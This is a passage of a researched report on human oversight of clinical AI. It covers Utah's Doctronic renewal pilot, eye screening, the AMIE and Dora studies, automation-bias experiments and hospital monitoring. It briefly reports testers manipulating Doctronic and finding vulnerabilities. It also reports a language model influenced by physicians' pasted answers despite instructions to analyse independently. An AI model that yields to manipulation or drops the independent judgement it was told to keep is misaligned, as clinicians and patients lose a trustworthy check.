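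The second physician reviewed only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. Both the 91% and the 97% are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, although the two pilots cover different medicines and may define agreement differently.

Both physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and both physicians could agree on the wrong answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's health record, which could reveal some of these omissions.

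Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. This might remove some of the nine unnecessary escalations per 100 requests, but could also remove some of the 19 useful ones. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But Doctronic's own physicians handle the escalated cases, so fewer escalations would presumably lower its costs.

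Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months of live use, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards would protect typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

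The pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after the public launch in January 2026. Its initial term ended in October 2026. The state can grant up to two 12-month extensions, but neither is automatic.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Every AI renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims. In its FAQ, the state describes the named physician as an accountable practitioner and says the agreements do not change professional licensing standards.

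Under the signed Doctronic agreement, the state licensing division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A court could still hold the company or the physician liable for harm, but the physician faces less risk of discipline from the licensing division than the name on the prescription suggests. The name also does not show that the physician reviewed the case.

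Utah can suspend only its own rules, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Diabetic eye screening without a specialist

Autonomous eye screening has a longer record. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina without causing symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular checks. In a primary care clinic, a trained staff member photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. No specialist reads the images before the patient receives the result.

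*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial of IDx-DR that led to the first US authorisation, in 2018. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The software detected 87.2% of cases of more than mild retinopathy, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. It could give a result for 96.1% of participants. A patient whose retinopathy was missed would have another chance of detection if they came back a year later.

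Usable photographs can be harder to take in ordinary clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a different system, made by Google and used in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often took them in badly lit rooms. Referring patients whose images can't be graded is a sensible form of escalation, but the specialist may be hours away, and the reason for the referral is sometimes the lighting rather than the patient's eyes.

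A referral also helps only if the patient attends. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 young people with diabetes to AI screening at their diabetes clinic or referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the screening, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 whose AI result was abnormal, 16 then saw an eye specialist.

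The results can be combined in a rough calculation for 100 people with the disease. The populations differed, so the totals are only illustrative.

| Step | People remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Have the AI screening | 100 |
| Get a result from the software | 96 |
| Get a correct referral | 84 |
| See the specialist | 54 |

On these figures, 30 people are lost to missed appointments and 12 to the software's errors, so a clinic would gain more from booking the specialist visit before the patient leaves than from a slightly more accurate model. Even so, 54 people would still see a specialist, far more than the 22 who would if the clinic relied on referral alone. This is the strongest evidence that automation can improve access, because the comparison group shows how many people would otherwise have gone without an examination.

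### Telephone calls after cataract surgery

Dora, an automated telephone assistant made by the British company Ufonia, calls patients a few weeks after cataract surgery. It asks about symptoms such as pain, redness and worsening vision, then recommends either discharge or review by a clinician.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant conducting telemedicine follow-up assessment for cataract surgery* (2024) tested Dora, an AI assistant that makes follow-up calls after cataract surgery, on 202 patients at two English hospitals. Dora completed 195 of the calls without human help. An eye doctor listened to the calls and decided separately whether to review or discharge each patient, so the study was a supervised comparison. Dora recommended review for 94% of the patients the doctor wanted to review, and discharge for 86% of those the doctor would have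 discharged.

Dora recommended discharge for 117 patients. The doctor listening to the conversations disagreed about four of them, but when staff called those four back, none needed further review. Of the 117, 11 later needed an unexpected change in their care, and the doctor would also have discharged all 11. A human check of the same conversations would therefore not have helped them. An eye examination might have helped, as might clear instructions to call if symptoms developed after discharge.

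### AMIE: AI takes the history and a physician approves the advice

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a conversational system for diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) describes a version that interviews the patient by text but leaves the advice to a physician.

The system takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. A separate program checks each reply and removes any advice about the patient's own diagnosis or treatment. After the conversation, the system writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician sees the note and draft beside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

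This is human-in-the-loop use even though the physician may review the case hours later, because no diagnosis or treatment plan reaches the patient without approval. Only the interview runs without a clinician, but during it the AI has to identify emergencies itself. If a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack, the system has to direct them to emergency care immediately, because a physician who reads the transcript that evening may be too late.

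The study used 60 scenarios with patient actors. It compared AMIE with a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans. Review also took less physician time than full consultations did in earlier work.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who can normally advise the patients they interview but were not allowed to here. The patients were also actors following a case description, so they did not abandon the chat because a child was crying, leave out an embarrassing symptom that nobody scripted, or get worse while they waited for a reply. The study shows that physicians can use the review screen, but it cannot show how often real patients would come to harm. In one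 example from the study, the AI's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and a physician who trusted the note could have missed it too.

AMIE has since been used with real patients under closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), 100 adults chatted with it before an urgent care appointment in Boston. Staff watched every conversation live and did not have to stop any of them. The patients then saw their clinician as planned. This is encouraging evidence about the conversations, but because of the live supervision and planned appointments, it does not test later review.

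### Is it better to automate?

Supporters of automation argue that without it, patients would often get no care. Doctronic's founders write that "the status quo is the biggest risk" and that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including cost, so faster renewals could prevent only a fraction of those deaths. The argument about access is plausible, but Utah has not yet shown that people who used the service would otherwise have gone without their medicine. The trial in young people with diabetes did show the equivalent for eye screening.

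The other argument for automation is that prior review may add little. When Doctronic's first physician asked for more information, the second physician usually thought the information was unnecessary. The doctor who listened to Dora's calls would have discharged all 11 patients who later needed a change in their care. A hospital might help more patients by moving its clinicians from routine approvals to escalated cases.

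In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that each renewal is a chance to check for side effects, new interactions and a better dose, and that patients who renew without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", as News From The States reports. The state kept the pilot running and has since set up a joint working group with the board.

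Much of this dispute depends on what happens at an ordinary renewal. Doctronic states in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a patient who answers the AI's questions may get a more thorough check than usual. But automation removes a useful safeguard if the clinic would have noticed an overdue blood test and called the patient in. Doctronic's benchmarks cover agreement with physicians, escalations, satisfaction and speed. Comparing patients' health after AI renewals and ordinary ones would do more to settle the question.

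The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the system is safe for independent use. The early results support this, since about 6 in every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that the first physician was not ready to approve. In the first stage, that physician could ask for more information, but once prior review ends, the patient would receive the medicine. As with an unread scan, nobody may notice a mistake until the patient falls ill.

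The evidence is better for automating eye screening than for automating renewals. A trial has compared automated eye screening with usual care, and patients have a fixed follow-up date, whereas Utah's published results come from a period when physicians still approved every renewal. For renewals, it would make sense to end prior review for the lowest-risk medicines first and keep it for blood thinners and heart drugs until the AI misses far fewer of the cases that worry physicians.

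### The five questions when AI acts first

| Question | Doctronic after prior review ends | Autonomous eye screening | AMIE with physician approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | After the renewal has gone to the pharmacy, unless someone escalates the case | After a referral, or when the software cannot grade the photographs | After the interview and before the patient gets any advice |
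| Which cases does the person see? | Escalated cases and all renewals for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Patients with an abnormal or missing result who attend their appointment | Every case |
| Does the person see the underlying evidence? | The patient's answers and prescription details, but not necessarily the health record | Yes, the specialist examines the eyes | The full transcript, but not the patient |
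| What happens if the person does nothing? | The patient receives the medicine | A negative result stands until the next screen, and a referral may lead nowhere | The patient gets no advice, which is dangerous if the case is urgent |
| Who can stop the system? | A pharmacist can send back one renewal, while Doctronic or the state can end the pilot | The clinic can stop using the software | The physician can withhold the advice in one case, while the organisation that runs the system controls its use |

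## Why reviewing clinicians miss AI errors

Every arrangement described so far depends at some point on a clinician recognising that the AI is wrong. Routine care seldom reveals how often clinicians do so, but researchers can plant errors in an experiment and count how many the reviewer misses. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories and written cases, where a mistake harms no patient.

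### The heart-sound experiment

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a system that has worked well begins to fail. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, based on published results for this kind of software. But the researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

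Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The AI's advice in the last block was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants accepted about 42% of the wrong recommendations. Half the participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's, and these unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the drop was not due to worse listening. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than people did without it.

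In the first block, when the AI was good, they had the opposite problem and rejected too many correct recommendations. They scored almost nine points less than if they had always agreed with the AI. By the review formula in the first section, they must have overturned between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. The bad AI that followed made them less accurate.

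After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported a decline.

### Why disagreements are hard to interpret

A doctor who disagrees with the AI on a yes-or-no question knows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. The last two columns below are calculated for a hypothetical doctor who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and makes mistakes independently of the AI.

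| | AI accuracy | AI errors in ten sounds | Expected disagreements in ten sounds | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 96% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 86% |
| Block 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 2.6 | 69% |
| Block 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | 4.4 | 27% |
| Block 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | 5.0 | 20% |
| Block 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 8.0 | 0% |

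A doctor who believes the advertised figure should expect the AI to be right in about six out of seven disagreements, so deferring to it is sensible. By the second block, deferring has become a mistake, but the doctor's only clue is about two more disagreements than expected in ten sounds, which a run of difficult recordings could also cause.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. On five-point scales, their confidence in their answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 over the experiment, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Among those who answered first, confidence in the unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although accuracy had not changed. Their trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement, but they call this tentative.

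The experiment differed from clinical practice in several ways. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced physicians, although experience did not affect the results. They had no patient to examine and no other test results. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most clinical software would. Once its advice was always wrong, anyone who noticed could score 100% by giving the opposite answer to each yes-or-no question. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong advice, because the pictures appeared only in the last block.

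### Accepting wrong advice

Clinicians who accept an AI's wrong answer may have looked less carefully because the AI had already analyzed the case, which is a simple form of automation bias. They may have looked carefully but interpreted what they saw in light of the AI's answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Or they may have reached the right answer on their own and then abandoned it, as some participants did with the heart sounds. These failures look the same in hospital records but need different remedies.

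In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

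| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions themselves, without using any AI, and presented them as the output of a new product. Sánchez also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of any system in clinical use. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time overall. If they reacted in the same way to a tool that was wrong in 2% of cases, they would be right 81.6% of the time, less than a percentage point below their accuracy with perfect advice. A department would be unlikely to notice the difference, but patients whose cases received wrong suggestions would still be at risk. Radiologists might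 also be less alert to such rare errors, in which case the experiment would understate how often they miss them.

Experience protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked a normal artery as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable with or without the mark. Each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

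A missing AI mark can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study from July 2026, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is unusually direct evidence that people search less when the software has found nothing, although the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

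People respond to a colleague's wrong advice much as they do to an AI's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong advice from language models

The reasons a language model gives for an answer can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

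Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

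Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what makes AI advice persuasive. They asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering, each physician saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited from textbooks and guidelines, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

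The physician was right and the AI wrong in 48 of the 736 decisions. When physicians thought none of the citations supported the AI, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23. Chanda and colleagues say that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. The numbers are small, citation quality was not randomised, and physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the passages more generously.

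### Rejecting correct advice

In the same study, physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The AI was right and the physician initially wrong in 171 decisions. Physicians corrected their answer in 110 of these and left the other 61 mistakes in place. By comparison, they gave up 17 right answers when the AI was wrong.

Clinicians can lose the benefit of an accurate system by relying on it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by one measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. His team calls this automation neglect. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult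 written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

### When a pair beats the better partner

A clinician working with an AI can outperform either one alone only if the two make different mistakes and the clinician can tell well enough which of them is wrong. In the first block of the heart-sound table, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. A doctor who always sides with the AI would be 90% accurate, and can do better only by choosing the right side in more than 69% of disagreements.

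Physicians in the dermatology study faced a harder version of this test. In 219 decisions, either the physician's own answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these (78%) and the physician in 48. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 (64%), far more than if they had always kept their own answers, but fewer than if they had always accepted the AI's.

The meta-analyses are consistent with this. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises recent ones on language models, which find that clinicians with AI do better than unaided clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, although results differ widely between studies and the risk of publication bias is substantial. The analysis of 52 clinical studies mentioned in the first section found that a clinician working with AI seldom outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Schlicker and colleagues compare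 their results with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone on the loss of accuracy when people worked with a reliable AI and the harm from working with an unreliable one.

According to Rajpurkar, collaboration worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, whereas uncertain AI advice made radiologists perform worse. He proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with the AI's advice shown only when the clinician is unsure. This would prevent many harmful interactions, but it works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy, and a malfunction like the one in the heart-sound experiment could make that confidence misleading.

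### Performance after the AI is switched off

Clinicians who get used to AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks possible ones on the video. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021, and after that the date determined whether it was switched on.

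The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

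This does not establish a loss of skill, because the comparison has no control group and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is another possible cause, since endoscopists who are much busier may find less whether or not they have used AI. The endoscopists in the study did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI but not the first 100 at each centre, compared with 795 in the earlier one.

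The endoscopists also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), which suggests that any adenomas they newly missed were mostly less dangerous. They had been practising for an average of 27.6 years, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. It is more likely that they searched less actively once they were used to a marker on the screen. If so, the effect might be easy to reverse, but patients seen on days without AI would still be worse off while it lasted.

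*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, with no clear lasting change after statistical adjustment.

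The two results may be compatible. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to smaller ones. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced endoscopists also includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The studies do not establish that AI erodes skill, but they justify checking how staff perform without it, especially where the software may be unavailable for days.

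### Does it help to judge first?

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's did not help in a study by Schlicker and colleagues, who had expected it to. In the last of four blocks, those who judged first scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The two groups' results changed differently over the four blocks, and chance would not easily explain the difference. But the gap in the last block alone has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

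A trial with 70 American physicians found no clear benefit from judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised them to see a language model's analysis of written cases before or after giving their own. Physicians who used only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who judged first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The researchers planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial tested how physicians use a good system, not whether judging first protects them against a faulty one.

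The order also seemed to affect the AI. In the judge-first group, physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the physician's answer influenced it. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should keep the clinician's answer out of the model's input.

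Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should keep clinicians from searching less or letting that answer shape how they interpret a scan, but it cannot stop them from abandoning a correct judgment afterwards. Physicians in the dermatology study all judged first, yet they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI. The case for judging first is therefore stronger in imaging, where the eye-tracking study found that people searched less, than in tasks where the difficulty is deciding whether to believe the AI.

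Having clinicians record their own assessment before they see the AI's output may still be worth the extra time for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help preserve diagnostic skills. It also leaves a record of the clinician's initial judgment, so a hospital can later work out which changes made after seeing the AI's output were improvements.

### Explanations, warnings and training

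Explanations have had mixed results. In an experiment reported in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. The reasoning helped on balance even though the researchers had left GPT-4's mistakes in it. But *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

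An explanation's value seems to depend on whether the clinician can check it against something else. If a model writes that a scan shows fluid around the lung, a radiologist can look at the scan. A heat map may show which part of an image influenced the software's output, but not whether the software interpreted that part correctly. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. Such an explanation may lead the clinician to trust the answer without providing a way to test it.

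Warnings about doubtful answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating given by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The heart-sound experiment gives reason for caution about the benchmark figure, because general accuracy stays the same when the system breaks down. The traffic light works only if the other models give the wrong answer a low rating, and they may detect planted errors more easily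 than errors that similar models tend to share.

Training alone is not enough, since the physicians in both trials with planted errors had completed it. But neither trial included untrained physicians for comparison, so training may still have reduced the harm.

### What these experiments can predict about practice

Laboratory results are a better guide to which errors clinicians will miss than to how many. In the heart-sound experiment, half of the recommendations were wrong. A clinician in practice might see one wrong answer in 50, between interruptions, which could make errors easier to miss, but could also catch them by examining the patient, ordering another test or asking a colleague. The 42% acceptance rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a hospital.

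Evidence from live use is mixed so far. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations that looked for signs that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. Notes from physicians who had the chatbot were indistinguishable from notes from those who did not, in diagnosis, treatment and every other area examined. This suggests that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how many they would have caught. In the paediatric emergency trial, clinicians removed most invented statements from discharge documents but corrected few misread abbreviations. This fits the laboratory finding that people catch errors they can easily check and miss those that look well supported.

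The experiments also suggest that an individual clinician, even an attentive one, will rarely notice a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy. If the heart-sound AI's accuracy slipped from 96% to 92%, its errors would double, but the illustrative doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with it on about 25 of every 100 recordings instead of 22. No one could distinguish that increase from an ordinary run of difficult cases. A hospital that pooled 10,000 recordings would see about 240 more disagreements, far more than chance would produce. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

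## Monitoring by the hospital after launch

A clinician who reviews AI output sees one patient at a time, but some failures, such as a gradual decline in accuracy, are visible only across hundreds of patients. Other failures produce no output to review. If a new scanner labels its images differently and the software stops receiving them, no wrong result appears. If an alert system starts to miss deteriorating patients on one ward, the nurses there just see fewer alerts.

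Only the hospital can look for these problems, because it has the data from every ward. It has to test the system before launch, decide whether to approve it, measure how it performs in live use, investigate anything unusual, correct faults and, if necessary, turn the system off.

### Silent deployment and approval

Silent deployment shows whether data reach the system correctly, how accurate it is on local patients and how many alerts to expect. The results can be very different from the developer's. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a silent trial by Kwong and colleagues in which a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, performed markedly worse when first tested on incoming patients.

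The test has to last longer if the condition is rare. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within eight percentage points, a hospital needs about 96 patients with the condition. If 2% of patients have it, the model has to score about 4,800 patients to find that many. For an equally precise estimate in a group that makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, the model would have to score about 48,000 patients in total.

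The hospital also needs a reliable way to tell whether the hidden output was right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer checked the output against the patients' actual condition at the time. A diagnosis code from the patient's discharge is easier to obtain, but it may be wrong. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, says silent trials should follow international guidelines and warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

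A good result in a silent test is not enough to justify a launch, because the test leaves out the staff's response. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that each move towards live use should require acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a procedure for returning to the previous arrangement. Without such criteria, a team that has spent a year installing a product may be tempted to accept whatever accuracy it achieves. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that hospitals should make access to the system's logs a condition of purchase. A hospital that learns only after signing the contract that the vendor keeps the logs may be unable to monitor the product at all.

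Language models complicate approval because staff can invent new uses without buying new software. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a platform on which users created 752 tasks and ran them 15,322 times. Only two of those tasks completed central review for use across the organisation. The paper suggests that being able to trace what people did may matter more than restricting who can write prompts. That is reasonable, since a committee would struggle to approve 752 tasks in advance, but the logs help only if someone checks the output of the 750 tasks that did not complete central review.

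### What a hospital can measure

The most useful information is whether each prediction was right, but this often arrives late. *Validation is not enough* estimates that establishing which patients had sepsis takes days to weeks, because it depends on coding or chart review. Some warning signs appear sooner, including missing data, delays in the data feed, a change in the number of alerts and slower responses from staff. If the number of alerts halves overnight, someone should check that laboratory results are still reaching the model, although the hospital may just have fewer ill patients.

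Accuracy figures also vary by chance. Suppose a system produces 200 alerts a month and 20% of them are right. The monthly figure will usually be between 14% and 26% even if nothing has changed, so a real fall to 15% could look like chance variation. Over three months, the normal range narrows to about 17% to 23%, and the same fall would probably be noticeable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 model whose area under the curve averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks in use, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. A manager who saw only the lowest figure might have concluded that the model was failing.

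Tracking more measures brings more false alarms. If a hospital tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, it will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of months.

An overall performance measure can also stay the same while the system gets worse. A model may still rank patients correctly from least to most ill but overstate everyone's risk, so that patients with a predicted risk of 40% now have a true risk of 20%. The area under the curve would not change because it measures only the ranking, but about half as many alerts would be right. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which predicted risks became less accurate while the ranking stayed relatively stable.

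*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes another measure, the double-fault rate, which is the share of cases that both the clinician and the AI get wrong. Suppose in 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors and unaided clinicians make 150, with both wrong in 15 cases. After an update, the AI makes only 80 errors, but clinicians also get 40 of those cases wrong. The AI has become more accurate, yet the number of errors that neither would catch has risen from 15 to 40. To measure this rate, a hospital needs clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The paper proposes doing this in every case, though a random sample would take less of clinicians' time.

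### Signals that led to action

El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 eligible studies or reports. They divided these into live monitoring, silent or near-live tests, studies of monitoring methods, tests of robustness before launch, and studies of governance and implementation. The evidence from live use was limited, came mostly from high-income countries and was concentrated in radiology. None of the 18 was a trial testing whether monitoring improves care.

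The review's most practical examples come from studies by Cook, Thomas, Rohren and Schinkel, each with colleagues. Thomas and colleagues studied DERM, the skin lesion software.

| Study | Signals | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues, imaging | Use of the software, images sent to the wrong place, technical and algorithmic failures, image characteristics, user feedback | Staff changed the routing rules, worked on technical faults and replaced a model |
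| Thomas and colleagues, skin lesions | Second reads, patients who came back, differences between software versions | Staff analysed the causes of errors and kept checking after updates |
| Rohren and colleagues, imaging | Differences between AI results and radiologists' reports, settled by adjudication | The team linked false alarms to scanner manufacturers and image artefacts |
| Schinkel and colleagues, blood cultures | Model accuracy, positive and contaminated cultures, admissions, mix of patients | The team used the results to judge whether the model needed correction, and performance stayed stable |

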